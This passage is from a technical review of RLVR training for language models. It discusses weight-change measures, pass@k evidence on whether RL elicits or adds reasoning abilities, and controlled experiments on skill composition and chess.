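The Fisher results are also hard to reconcile with the three-gate account. Zhu and colleagues argue that training avoids the directions that affect outputs most. But the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients, and training the most sensitive weights worked well. The disagreement may arise partly because Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a proxy for sensitivity instead of measuring it directly. They also mapped visible changes in bf16, whereas Zhang and colleagues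 measured gradients.

### Which findings do not depend on rounding

Most weights appear unchanged largely because rounding in storage hides small updates. Almost every weight changes in FP32, but that count is no better as a measure of distance because it includes even the tiniest adjustments. The size of the changes is more informative. Altaf found that the SFT stage of OLMo 2 1B changed the weights by 9.8% of their overall size, while its reinforcement learning stage changed them by less than 0.5%. Rounding cannot explain a difference that large, although the two stages differed in more than the training method.

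The evidence that changes fall in consistent places is good but less clear-cut. Separate runs repeatedly share more changed weights than expected by chance, but part of the overlap may be because the same small weights cross the rounding threshold most easily. The Fisher experiment offers some support that does not depend on stored changes. Weights selected before training remained useful throughout it, and about three quarters of the top 0.1% of weights at the start were still there after 1,000 steps.

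### Why weight distance is a poor guide to behavior

Even an accurate measure of how far the weights have moved would not show how much a model's behavior has changed. Altaf added random changes to the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real post-training update in every matrix. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the real update produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%.

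Under the approximation KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ, the KL divergence depends strongly on the direction of the weight change Δ. By Zhang and colleagues' averages, a weight in the top 0.1% has about 4,600 times as much Fisher information as a typical weight outside it. Leaving aside interactions between weights, the same change to each would contribute about 4,600 times as much to the KL divergence for the weight in the top 0.1%. A count of changed weights does not reflect this difference.

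How much a weight affects behavior also depends on the prompt. A weight that hardly affects answers to mathematics problems might strongly affect whether a model refuses a dangerous request. So letting training change only a few weights would not necessarily keep the model's behavior close to the base model's.

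## Whether the base model could already solve the problems

To test whether RLVR has given a model a new ability, researchers give the base model and the trained model hundreds or thousands of tries at each problem and compare which problems each solves. The trained model solves more problems when each gets one try, but the base model often overtakes it when both get enough tries. Many researchers infer that RLVR works mainly by elicitation, meaning that it makes a model reliably do what it could already do occasionally.

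### Where base models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that other developers had trained on mathematics using GRPO. They sampled 128 responses per problem on most of their six test sets and 1,024 on the two smallest, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

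The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models overtook them when both were given more tries, somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate-level questions in mathematics and science, the 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for high AIME scores, led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with one try but fell behind with more. Models trained on programming or on geometry problems with diagrams showed the same pattern.

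The trained models also solved very few problems that their base models had not. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not.

The size of the loss depends on how long training lasts. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

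| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 training steps, the model had made most of its gain in pass@1 and lost almost no coverage, the share of problems it can solve within many tries. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. The choice of algorithm mattered less than the length of training. All six algorithms tested left pass@256 on MATH-500 slightly above the base model's, and three of them did so on Omni-MATH.

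A weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) did not prevent the loss of coverage. Pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's recovered only a little of the lost coverage.

### What the inference to elicitation assumes

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what its trained version can do. If the base model eventually solves everything the trained model solves, they argue, then training has added reliability and no new reasoning. That conclusion rests on several assumptions:

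1. Right answers come from sound reasoning and not from luck.
2. Solving a problem once in k tries counts as being able to solve it. Yue and colleagues defend values of 128 and 1,024 as affordable in practice.
3. When both models solve a problem, they solve it in the same way.
4. A fall in the total number of solved problems isn't hiding gains on some of them.
5. The test problems would reveal a new ability if the model had one. On MATH-500, the base model already solves 96% of problems within 256 tries, which leaves little room for a new ability to show up.

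To test whether the base and trained models reason alike, Yue and colleagues had each model write 16 responses to each of two AIME problems. They computed every response's perplexity under the base model, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. The trained model's responses had perplexities as low as those of the base model's more predictable responses, so they look like text the base model could easily have written.

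Two problems are a very small sample, though, and an average over tokens can obscure how unlikely a decisive step was. A 1,000-token response might contain one token with a probability of one in a million under the base model, with the rest unremarkable. The base model would almost never take that step, but the token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses become a serious concern when k, the number of tries per problem, is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries.

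To check whether right answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without any working. The base model then had sound solutions to five of six hard problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model to four of six. These checks make it unlikely that luck explains most of the base model's successes, but the AIME check covered only a few problems.

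Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that luck explains the base model's apparent lead. They propose CoT-pass@k, which uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts a response as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before the answer, are correct. Suppose a model writes 1,024 responses to a problem, eight reach the right answer, and only one of those eight has sound reasoning. Then pass@256 is about 90%, but CoT-pass@256 is 25%.

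The experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, which was trained from it. On plain pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 tries. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized the solutions. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon found solutions with sound reasoning too, and the trained model showed no advantage on Minerva.

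If these grades are right, DAPO-32B soundly solved some problems that its base model had not soundly solved in 1,024 tries. But the grader was itself a language model, an 8-billion-weight one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, because there were too many solutions to read by hand. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and reported results under three rules, which required at least one check, a majority, or all of them to pass. They also read some of its verdicts on the hardest problems and found it fairly reliable.

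Repeated checks reduce random mistakes, but not a consistent bias. Wrongly accepting bad reasoning would mostly help the base model, which produces more of it, so that bias can't easily explain the gap. The gap could come from wrongly rejecting terse but valid solutions. The grader had to judge whether reasoning was complete as well as correct, and the two models write at very different lengths. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 1,426 tokens per response for this base model on mathematics problems and 4,989 for DAPO-32B. A grader trained on long, explicit reasoning might well mark the shorter solutions down. A better test would have mathematicians grade a random sample from both models without knowing which model wrote each solution.

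Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group, GRPO gives sound responses an average advantage of

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and it gives flawed responses −p(α − β)/σ. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, these come to about +0.97 and −0.24. Sound reasoning gains on average whenever it reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. If a shortcut works more often than honest working, the signs flip and training reinforces the shortcut.

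Even when training favors sound reasoning on average, each flawed response that reaches the right answer still earns a positive advantage. After 180 steps in the paper's reproduction of the DAPO run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

### Counting problems kept, lost and gained

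The total number of problems a model solves can fall even if it learns to solve some new ones, so Wu and colleagues tracked each problem separately. They treat a solution as within a model's reach, or in its "empirical support", if the model's probability of producing it exceeds a small threshold. In practice, they check whether a correct answer appears in a large sample. They count a problem as kept if both the base model and the trained model solve it, lost if only the base model does, and gained if only the trained model does. For most models, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and at least 1,024 per problem on tests of science, logic, factual knowledge and programming.

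| Trained model | Kept | Lost | Gained | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but the losses were usually small. In the five larger comparisons, the models could still solve between 93% and 99% of the problems their base models could. Most of these base models had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions through SFT, so the table gives little evidence about RLVR applied straight after pretraining. OLMo 2 had by far the largest share of gains, but Wu and colleagues drew only 256 samples per problem for it, so more of its gains and losses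 could be due to chance.

Some gains came from formatting answers correctly. On two puzzle tasks, the base model could partly solve the problems but often failed to give its answer in the required format, and RLVR fixed that. Wu and colleagues made their answer extraction more forgiving so that the base model wouldn't lose credit for sound solutions in the wrong format.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once with SFT and once with DAPO, and tested both versions with 256 tries on six sets of mathematics problems. Across the six sets, SFT gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every k they tested. Solutions from a stronger model can contain methods that the student would rarely find by itself.

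The proofs in *The Invisible Leash* put little practical limit on what RLVR can learn, so the case for the "leash" depends on the counts. The first proof shows that on-policy training can never give probability to a response that has zero probability under the base model, because the model never samples it. But a softmax gives every response some probability, so this theorem excludes nothing in practice. A second result covers responses that are merely rare, and lets their probability grow by a factor of up to e^(2ηTK), where η is the step size, T the number of tokens and K the number of updates. With η at 0.000001, 5,000 tokens and 1,000 updates, the factor is about 22,000, enough to turn a very rare solution into a common one. The derivation also treats each token's score separately, but in a real model, training on one problem can raise the probability of an unsampled solution to another.

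The counts cannot show whether the model's methods have changed, since a problem counts as kept even if the trained model solves it by a new method. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, measured the variety of solutions to each problem. They drew 256 responses per problem, grouped those with similar text, and counted the groups. On AIME 2024, a 1.5B base model averaged 4.4 distinct correct solutions and 88 distinct wrong ones. After RLVR, it averaged 3.3 and 46. A version trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 22 correct and 82 wrong. Adding RLVR after that SFT left about 22 correct but reduced the wrong ones to 23. On programming problems, RLVR cut a 7B model's distinct correct solutions from 24 to 6.

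Matsutani and colleagues attribute the base model's advantage at large k to this narrowing, but it can only be part of the cause. Pass@k on a problem depends on the total probability of all correct solutions, so a model that always uses the same correct method scores 100%. Pass@k at large k falls only when training makes every correct solution to some problem rare. Their grouping also compares strings of characters, so it partly measures variety in wording.

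### What zero successes prove

Claims about new abilities depend on problems that the base model never solved in its sample. If n independent tries all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate p comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
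| 8,192 | 0.037% (about 1 in 2,700) |
| 16,384 | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,500) |

A model that solves a problem in 1.2% of tries has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. A model that fails 256 times may therefore still be very likely to solve the problem in the next 256. Showing with 95% confidence that its success rate is below one in a million would take about three million tries without a success.

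The bound also applies only to a single problem chosen in advance, but researchers usually pick out the failures from a long list. If 100 problems each have a true success rate of 1.2%, about five of them will show no successes in 256 tries by chance, and those five will probably look newly solvable when retested. The same arithmetic applies to tests for rare harmful behavior, where 8,192 harmless responses are still consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 2,700.

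### Overtraining on problems the model can already solve

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that falling coverage doesn't mean RLVR teaches nothing new. Most training runs sample about eight responses per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and a model with that rate would almost always solve the problem within 256 tries. Further training on the problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256.

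RLVR trains mostly on problems the model can already solve. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on 7,500 problems, the share it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Over the last 15 epochs, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

To find out which training problems lower pass@256, separate models were each trained only on problems with zero, one, four or eight right answers out of eight. Training on problems with zero right answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on both of the harder test sets. Training on problems with more right answers tended to lower it, with larger drops at higher success rates.

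The model can sometimes solve many of the problems in the zero group, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail eight tries in a row 66% of the time. When all eight responses are wrong, training has no right answer to reinforce. Standard GRPO would skip those responses, but Yuan and colleagues gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, so training made the sampled mistakes less likely and moved their probability to other responses. This could raise pass@256 by making the model's attempts more varied, even if the model learned no new method.

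Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), a training method based on this finding, gives about two thirds of the weight to problems with no right answers in eight attempts and none to problems with four or more right answers. The table compares BBG's pass@256 with that of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

| Test set | Base model | REINFORCE | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
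| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG kept most of GRPO's gain in pass@1, scoring 75.6% on MATH-500 against GRPO's 77.5% and the base model's 64.5%. It preserved coverage on three of the sets, and the jump on AIME 2025 was three problems out of 30 in a single training run. Stopping early also helped. In a run with a related method, pass@256 on Minerva was 79.4% after five passes and 77.9% after all 20, though pass@1 was about three points lower after five.

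Yuan and colleagues also looked for new abilities in ordinary RLVR. The base model failed 265 of 976 test problems in all 256 tries. After two passes of training, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once in 256 tries. But it solved only three of the 70 five times or more, and it solved 43 exactly once, which is weak evidence of any change.

Even those three could be luck. The chance of getting no successes in one set of 256 tries and at least five in another is at most about 0.9%, whatever the problem's true success rate. Over 976 problems, unchanged success rates could therefore produce up to nine such cases on average, although the realistic number is lower because few problems have the success rate that makes this most likely. The evidence for losses is much stronger. By the end of training, the model failed every time on 152 problems that the base model had solved. The base model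 had solved 32 of these at least five times, which is too many such cases to plausibly be chance.

### Which problems drop out

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, asks which problems a model stops being able to solve, and sorts them by the base model's success rate:

- **Easy:** above 60%.
- **Reachable:** from 10% to 60%.
- **Boundary:** from about 0.2% to 10%, so that one try usually fails but 256 tries have more than a 40% chance of success.
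- **Out of reach:** below about 0.2%.

GRPO can do the most harm on boundary problems, which the base model rarely solves. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight responses contains no right answer 92% of the time, so GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the shared weights, and the model may lose the rare correct solution before ever sampling it. Zhou reports that GRPO lowered pass@256 on boundary problems by 39 points in a test on 3,000 problems.

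The proposed remedy has the base model try each problem eight times before training on it. If all eight tries fail, a KL penalty towards the base model replaces the reward for that problem. Otherwise, GRPO proceeds as usual. This protected about 70% of the training problems. On Omni-MATH, average pass@256 over three runs was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for plain GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. Pass@1 also rose from 25.1% with plain GRPO to 29.0%. On boundary problems, the 39-point loss became a gain of about two points. A KL penalty on all problems did less well, with a pass@256 of 70.3% and a pass@1 of 23.8% in a single run.

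These figures need replication before anyone relies on them. The base model's scores, and those of the first GRPO run at one and 256 tries, match Yue and colleagues' published values to the decimal, although Zhou describes new measurements from a much longer run with larger batches. The paper also reports about 201 lost problems in one table and about 654 lost boundary problems in another, without explaining how the two totals relate.

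If the results hold, both remedies work even though they treat the hardest problems in opposite ways. BBG concentrates training on problems with no successes in eight tries, while the selective anchor withholds the reward from them. This could happen if most of the damage spreads from easier problems through the shared weights. BBG would then reduce the training that causes the damage, and the anchor would limit changes to the model's behavior where damage is likely. The token-swapping experiments also suggest that higher accuracy need not reduce coverage so much, since a base model with 4% of its tokens taken from the RL model kept more variety than the RL model itself.

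### What pass@k can and cannot settle

One sound solution shows that a base model can solve a problem, and thorough program tests or machine-checked proofs can confirm the solution without a fallible grader. Repeated sampling can also show that training has made a solution much rarer, if the base model found it several times. There is good evidence that base models can solve most of the problems that their RLVR versions solve, and that long training on a narrow set of problems often makes models lose some of those solutions.

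When a base model fails at pass@k, this shows only that its success rate is below some bound, not that it lacks the ability. Even after 8,192 failures, a policy that always succeeds could be only 7.9 nats from the base model. When a trained model solves a new problem, pass@k also can't show whether it learned a new method or can now string together familiar steps in chains too long for the base model to complete. Results from one training run don't set a limit for all others, and ProRL reports that much longer training does produce new solutions.

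Using pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. A programmer with good tests can do that, but a person who has to read 1,000 arguments to find a sound one may not be able to.

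## Controlled tasks that test for new abilities

Whether a trained model's method is new depends partly on what was in its base model's pretraining data. Researchers can't determine this for ordinary benchmarks, because developers rarely disclose their pretraining data, and even published collections are too large to search for every method a model could have learned. Some researchers therefore pretrain small models on data they control. Others invent tasks, such as puzzles in a made-up programming language, so that the pretraining data can't have included the solutions.

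### Which pretrained behaviors RL amplifies

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights on mathematical text and three sets of worked solutions. Each set has a recognizable format, with two in different styles of code and the third in ordinary prose. They then trained the models on grade-school word problems with PPO. Each model soon wrote nearly all its solutions in one format, usually within the first pass through the problems, and accuracy rose fastest during the switch.

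RL usually settled on the format in which the model was already most accurate, even if another was more common. Before RL, one small model wrote 62% of its solutions in the first code style and 28% in the second, called TinyGSM, yet RL settled on TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first style in pretraining, RL settled on that style instead, although the model was less accurate in it. Final accuracy was lower as a result. With all three datasets in pretraining, the small model settled on TinyGSM and the large one on prose.

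RL here selected among formats the model had learned in pretraining, which is clearly elicitation. But it also improved a model that had seen only TinyGSM solutions, so format selection doesn't explain the whole gain. With a stronger KL penalty (β = 0.01 instead of 0.001), the model still wrote some solutions in prose. Pass@1 ended about the same as with the weaker penalty, and pass@64 stayed level instead of falling slightly.

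Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied RL at many points during the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model. RL raised accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18% at a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion of the 50 billion pretraining tokens. RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretrained checkpoint, but when applied after SFT it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of coverage that other studies report to the SFT stage.

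That conclusion seems too strong. In the comparisons on natural benchmarks, base models often needed more than 32 tries to overtake their trained versions, and some of those models had gone straight from pretraining to RL. The result about pretraining data is more useful. On harder competition problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics to pretraining increased the gain from RL much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

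### Chess from pretraining to RL

Chess lets researchers check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on the move sequences of human games. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used GRPO to train the models on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

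Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the results followed a simple rule:

pass@1 after RL = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(C/C₀).

C is the compute spent on RL, C₀ is a fixed reference amount, and f and g are functions fitted to the runs. Models that predicted human games better before RL solved more puzzles after it, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at low RL compute and 0.99 at high RL compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute raised pass@1 by a roughly constant amount, which was larger for models with more pretraining. The rule covers only runs that had not yet leveled off, so it does not estimate a ceiling on RL's gains.

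Pretraining mattered even more for coverage. In the larger models, pass@16 hardly moved during RL, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it more than RL did. For pass@1, the best share of compute to spend on RL grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. Shen and colleagues found a similar link between pretraining and RL in a 1-billion-weight language model trained on mathematics. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained general-purpose models with 7 and 8 billion weights on chess puzzles, and their accuracy plateaued even after SFT on 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3. The paper suggests this was because the models lacked chess knowledge from pretraining.

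Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favored, while the correct one stayed outside the top three. Raising all the original probabilities to a common power, as in power sampling, reproduced these changes only moderately well.

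The correct move's rank before RL explains part of the contrast. If the move is already in the top three, RL can't raise it from a low rank. On a hard puzzle, the correct move often starts far down the list, and GRPO strongly reinforces the rare success. If the model never samples the correct move, training on other puzzles can strengthen whatever wrong move it already prefers.

Repeated sampling may still easily find a move with a probability below 5%. At 4%, the move would appear at least once in 128 tries more than 99% of the time. But many puzzles require several good moves in a row, and three moves at 4% each would occur together only about once in 16,000 tries. RL could make such a solution common even if repeated sampling would have found every individual move in it.

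### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote functions that transform strings, for example by reversing or repeating them, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. The model first learned each function with its definition in view. They then removed the definitions and had the model predict the output of calls such as func_2(func_16(x), 3), an example from a 2025 blog post of the same title about the paper.

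Yuan and colleagues found that RL on single functions did not teach a model to nest them. Once training included calls nested two deep, the model also improved on calls nested more deeply than those in training. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers had no such effect. The new skill also carried over to the number puzzle Countdown if the model already knew the basic operations. On single functions, the base model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts per problem rose, but on calls nested three or more deep the trained model kept a clear lead. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed new skills because they tested models on tasks that base models could already do.

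Other groups found composition harder to teach. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each part needs the answer to the one before. If SFT had included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without them, RL brought no improvement, although the model could do each part alone. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar failure on strings passed through four functions:

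| Training | Accuracy, all 21 functions | Accuracy, 11 functions that preserve length |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | under 3% | under 3% |
| SFT on compositions | about 40% | about 48% |
| The same SFT, then RL | about 50% | about 61% |

RL alone had twice the token budget. Ma and Anand (2026) go further in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. In their programming experiments, SFT taught models to compose if its examples allowed no shortcuts, and RL maintained the skill but did not extend it to greater depths.

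The starting success rate may explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues included two-function calls, which a model might occasionally get right before it has learned to compose functions. On tasks with four or five parts, such a model would almost never earn a reward.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million weights on word problems that require 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then varied the difficulty of the problems used for RL. A solution counted only if every step was correct, which ruled out lucky guesses. On problems in the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. Training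 on much easier or much harder problems helped less.

RL also depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. In another experiment, the pretraining data included long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, while any problems in a second setting, such as a school, had only two operations. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the data, RL could not teach the model to solve long problems in it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model had already learned to solve long problems in the first setting, so RL only had to combine that reasoning with a little knowledge of the second.

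Results on more realistic tasks are mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-weight model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on the separate problems. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and tested them on problems that need two at once. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill alone but mostly failed to combine them. Together with the string experiments, this suggests that practice at combining skills matters more than practice at the separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that training on combined tasks helps with single skills more than training on single skills helps with combined tasks.

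The shape of a combination matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Models learned trees that divide the work evenly before deep, lopsided ones, and they kept struggling with trees that put most of the work on the right-hand side. They also solved some shapes that never appeared in training, so they were not just reusing whole solutions.

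### Starting from no successes

RL needs the model to succeed at least occasionally, but a reward for partial progress can sometimes produce the first successes. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) rewrote the puzzle game Manufactoria in their own programming language. Each program can use only two kinds of component and must accept or reject robots according to the colored tape they carry. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 tries at each of 100 test problems, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%.

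Ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the share of tests each program passed, which improved partial scores for about 100 steps but left complete solutions extremely rare. From that checkpoint, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. The model may have been learning during that plateau, because each step sampled 768 programs, and even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced a complete solution about every 13 steps.

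On a harder family of puzzles, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit. Practice on some related puzzles could replace partial credit. Practice at matching color patterns led to success on the target family, which also involves finding patterns, but equally difficult practice at reading colors as binary numbers did not.

Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It learned to handle features such as gravity and a moving container separately, then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them in new ways, up from nearly none. This is much better than the results on combined problems in *OMEGA*, perhaps because programs can join separate modules, while a mathematical solution may need a new plan. The model still solved almost none of the problems that required recognizing an unfamiliar kind of motion, such as a perfectly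 repeating path.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could check whether each step the model took was new. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings one rule at a time, using an invented system of rules. The RL task was to reduce a string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the step-by-step solution exceeded this limit, so the model needed valid shortcuts that had never appeared in pretraining.

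RL first made the single steps more reliable and then began to merge them. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", the model learned to reduce "bae" directly to "a". On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each, while the RL model solved such problems within 16 tries. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid because the model learned to copy every step of those solutions, including invalid ones. GRPO also learns from failed solutions, where invalid steps were more common.

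The shortcuts also depended on the pretraining data, emerging reliably only when it contained runs of consecutive reductions. A control with as many reductions overall but fewer in a row did worse.

The same approach worked on Qwen3-4B, which Abdulsalam and colleagues first taught to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. On four levels where that method exceeded the token limit, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 tries after RL, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. The starting model did solve 39 of 40 circuits when the gate-by-gate method fit within the limit, so its failures on the longer ones came at least partly from the limit itself. RL taught the model shortcuts, including one that training had never required, but with a higher token limit the starting model might have solved many of the same circuits gate by gate.

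### When rewarding the answer teaches the right steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, treat reasoning as a series of choices among operations the model already knows. The reward depends only on the final answer. For each operation at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(right answer | the model chooses this operation) / P(right answer | it chooses another).

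In their model, training makes the operation more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. When the correct operations have a large enough advantage throughout training, the number of updates needed to learn the whole sequence grows with the square of its length. If getting part of the sequence right doesn't make a correct final answer more likely, learning can take exponentially long.

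If the base model is weak, RL can train it away from the correct choice. Suppose a problem has two steps, and after the right first step the model completes the second correctly only 5% of the time. After a wrong first step, it guesses the right answer 20% of the time. The right first step leads to a correct answer only a quarter as often as the wrong one, so training suppresses it. If earlier training had raised success on the second step to 50%, the right first step would succeed 2.5 times as often as the wrong one, and the same reward would reinforce it. Barzilai and colleagues prove that RL can settle permanently on a wrong sequence in this way, even when the correct one is simple and the model can represent it.

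The theory doesn't account for how much sampling it takes to find the first success. It assumes the model keeps sampling until an answer passes, which may never happen in practice. It also keeps the operations fixed, so it covers learning to combine skills but not learning a new one.

### A 20-step problem with no new steps

In the earlier example of a task with 20 independent steps, training raised the success rate per step from 10% to 95% and moved the model about 40 nats from its base, or about 2 nats per step. The table shows the path from the base model to the trained one, assuming that the model writes all 20 steps even after a mistake.

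| Success rate per step | Chance of completing the task | KL from the base model, per response (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0 |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 27 |
| 90% | 12% | 35 |
| 95% | 36% | 40 |

A model that gets each step right 50% of the time has learned a great deal, but it would probably fail all of 1,000 attempts at the full task. As its accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the full task rises about 30-fold. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a new ability appearing suddenly.

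Training on single steps could start this process, because a group of eight attempts at one step contains a success 57% of the time, whereas a model trained on the full task would never receive a reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* by training models only on one-operation problems in invented systems of algebra, then testing them on problems with two to five operations. Accuracy on a whole problem had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.96 with the product of the accuracies on its steps. Unlike the models in the string experiments, these did not need to practice combining operations, perhaps because they could already work through an expression and mainly needed to make fewer mistakes.

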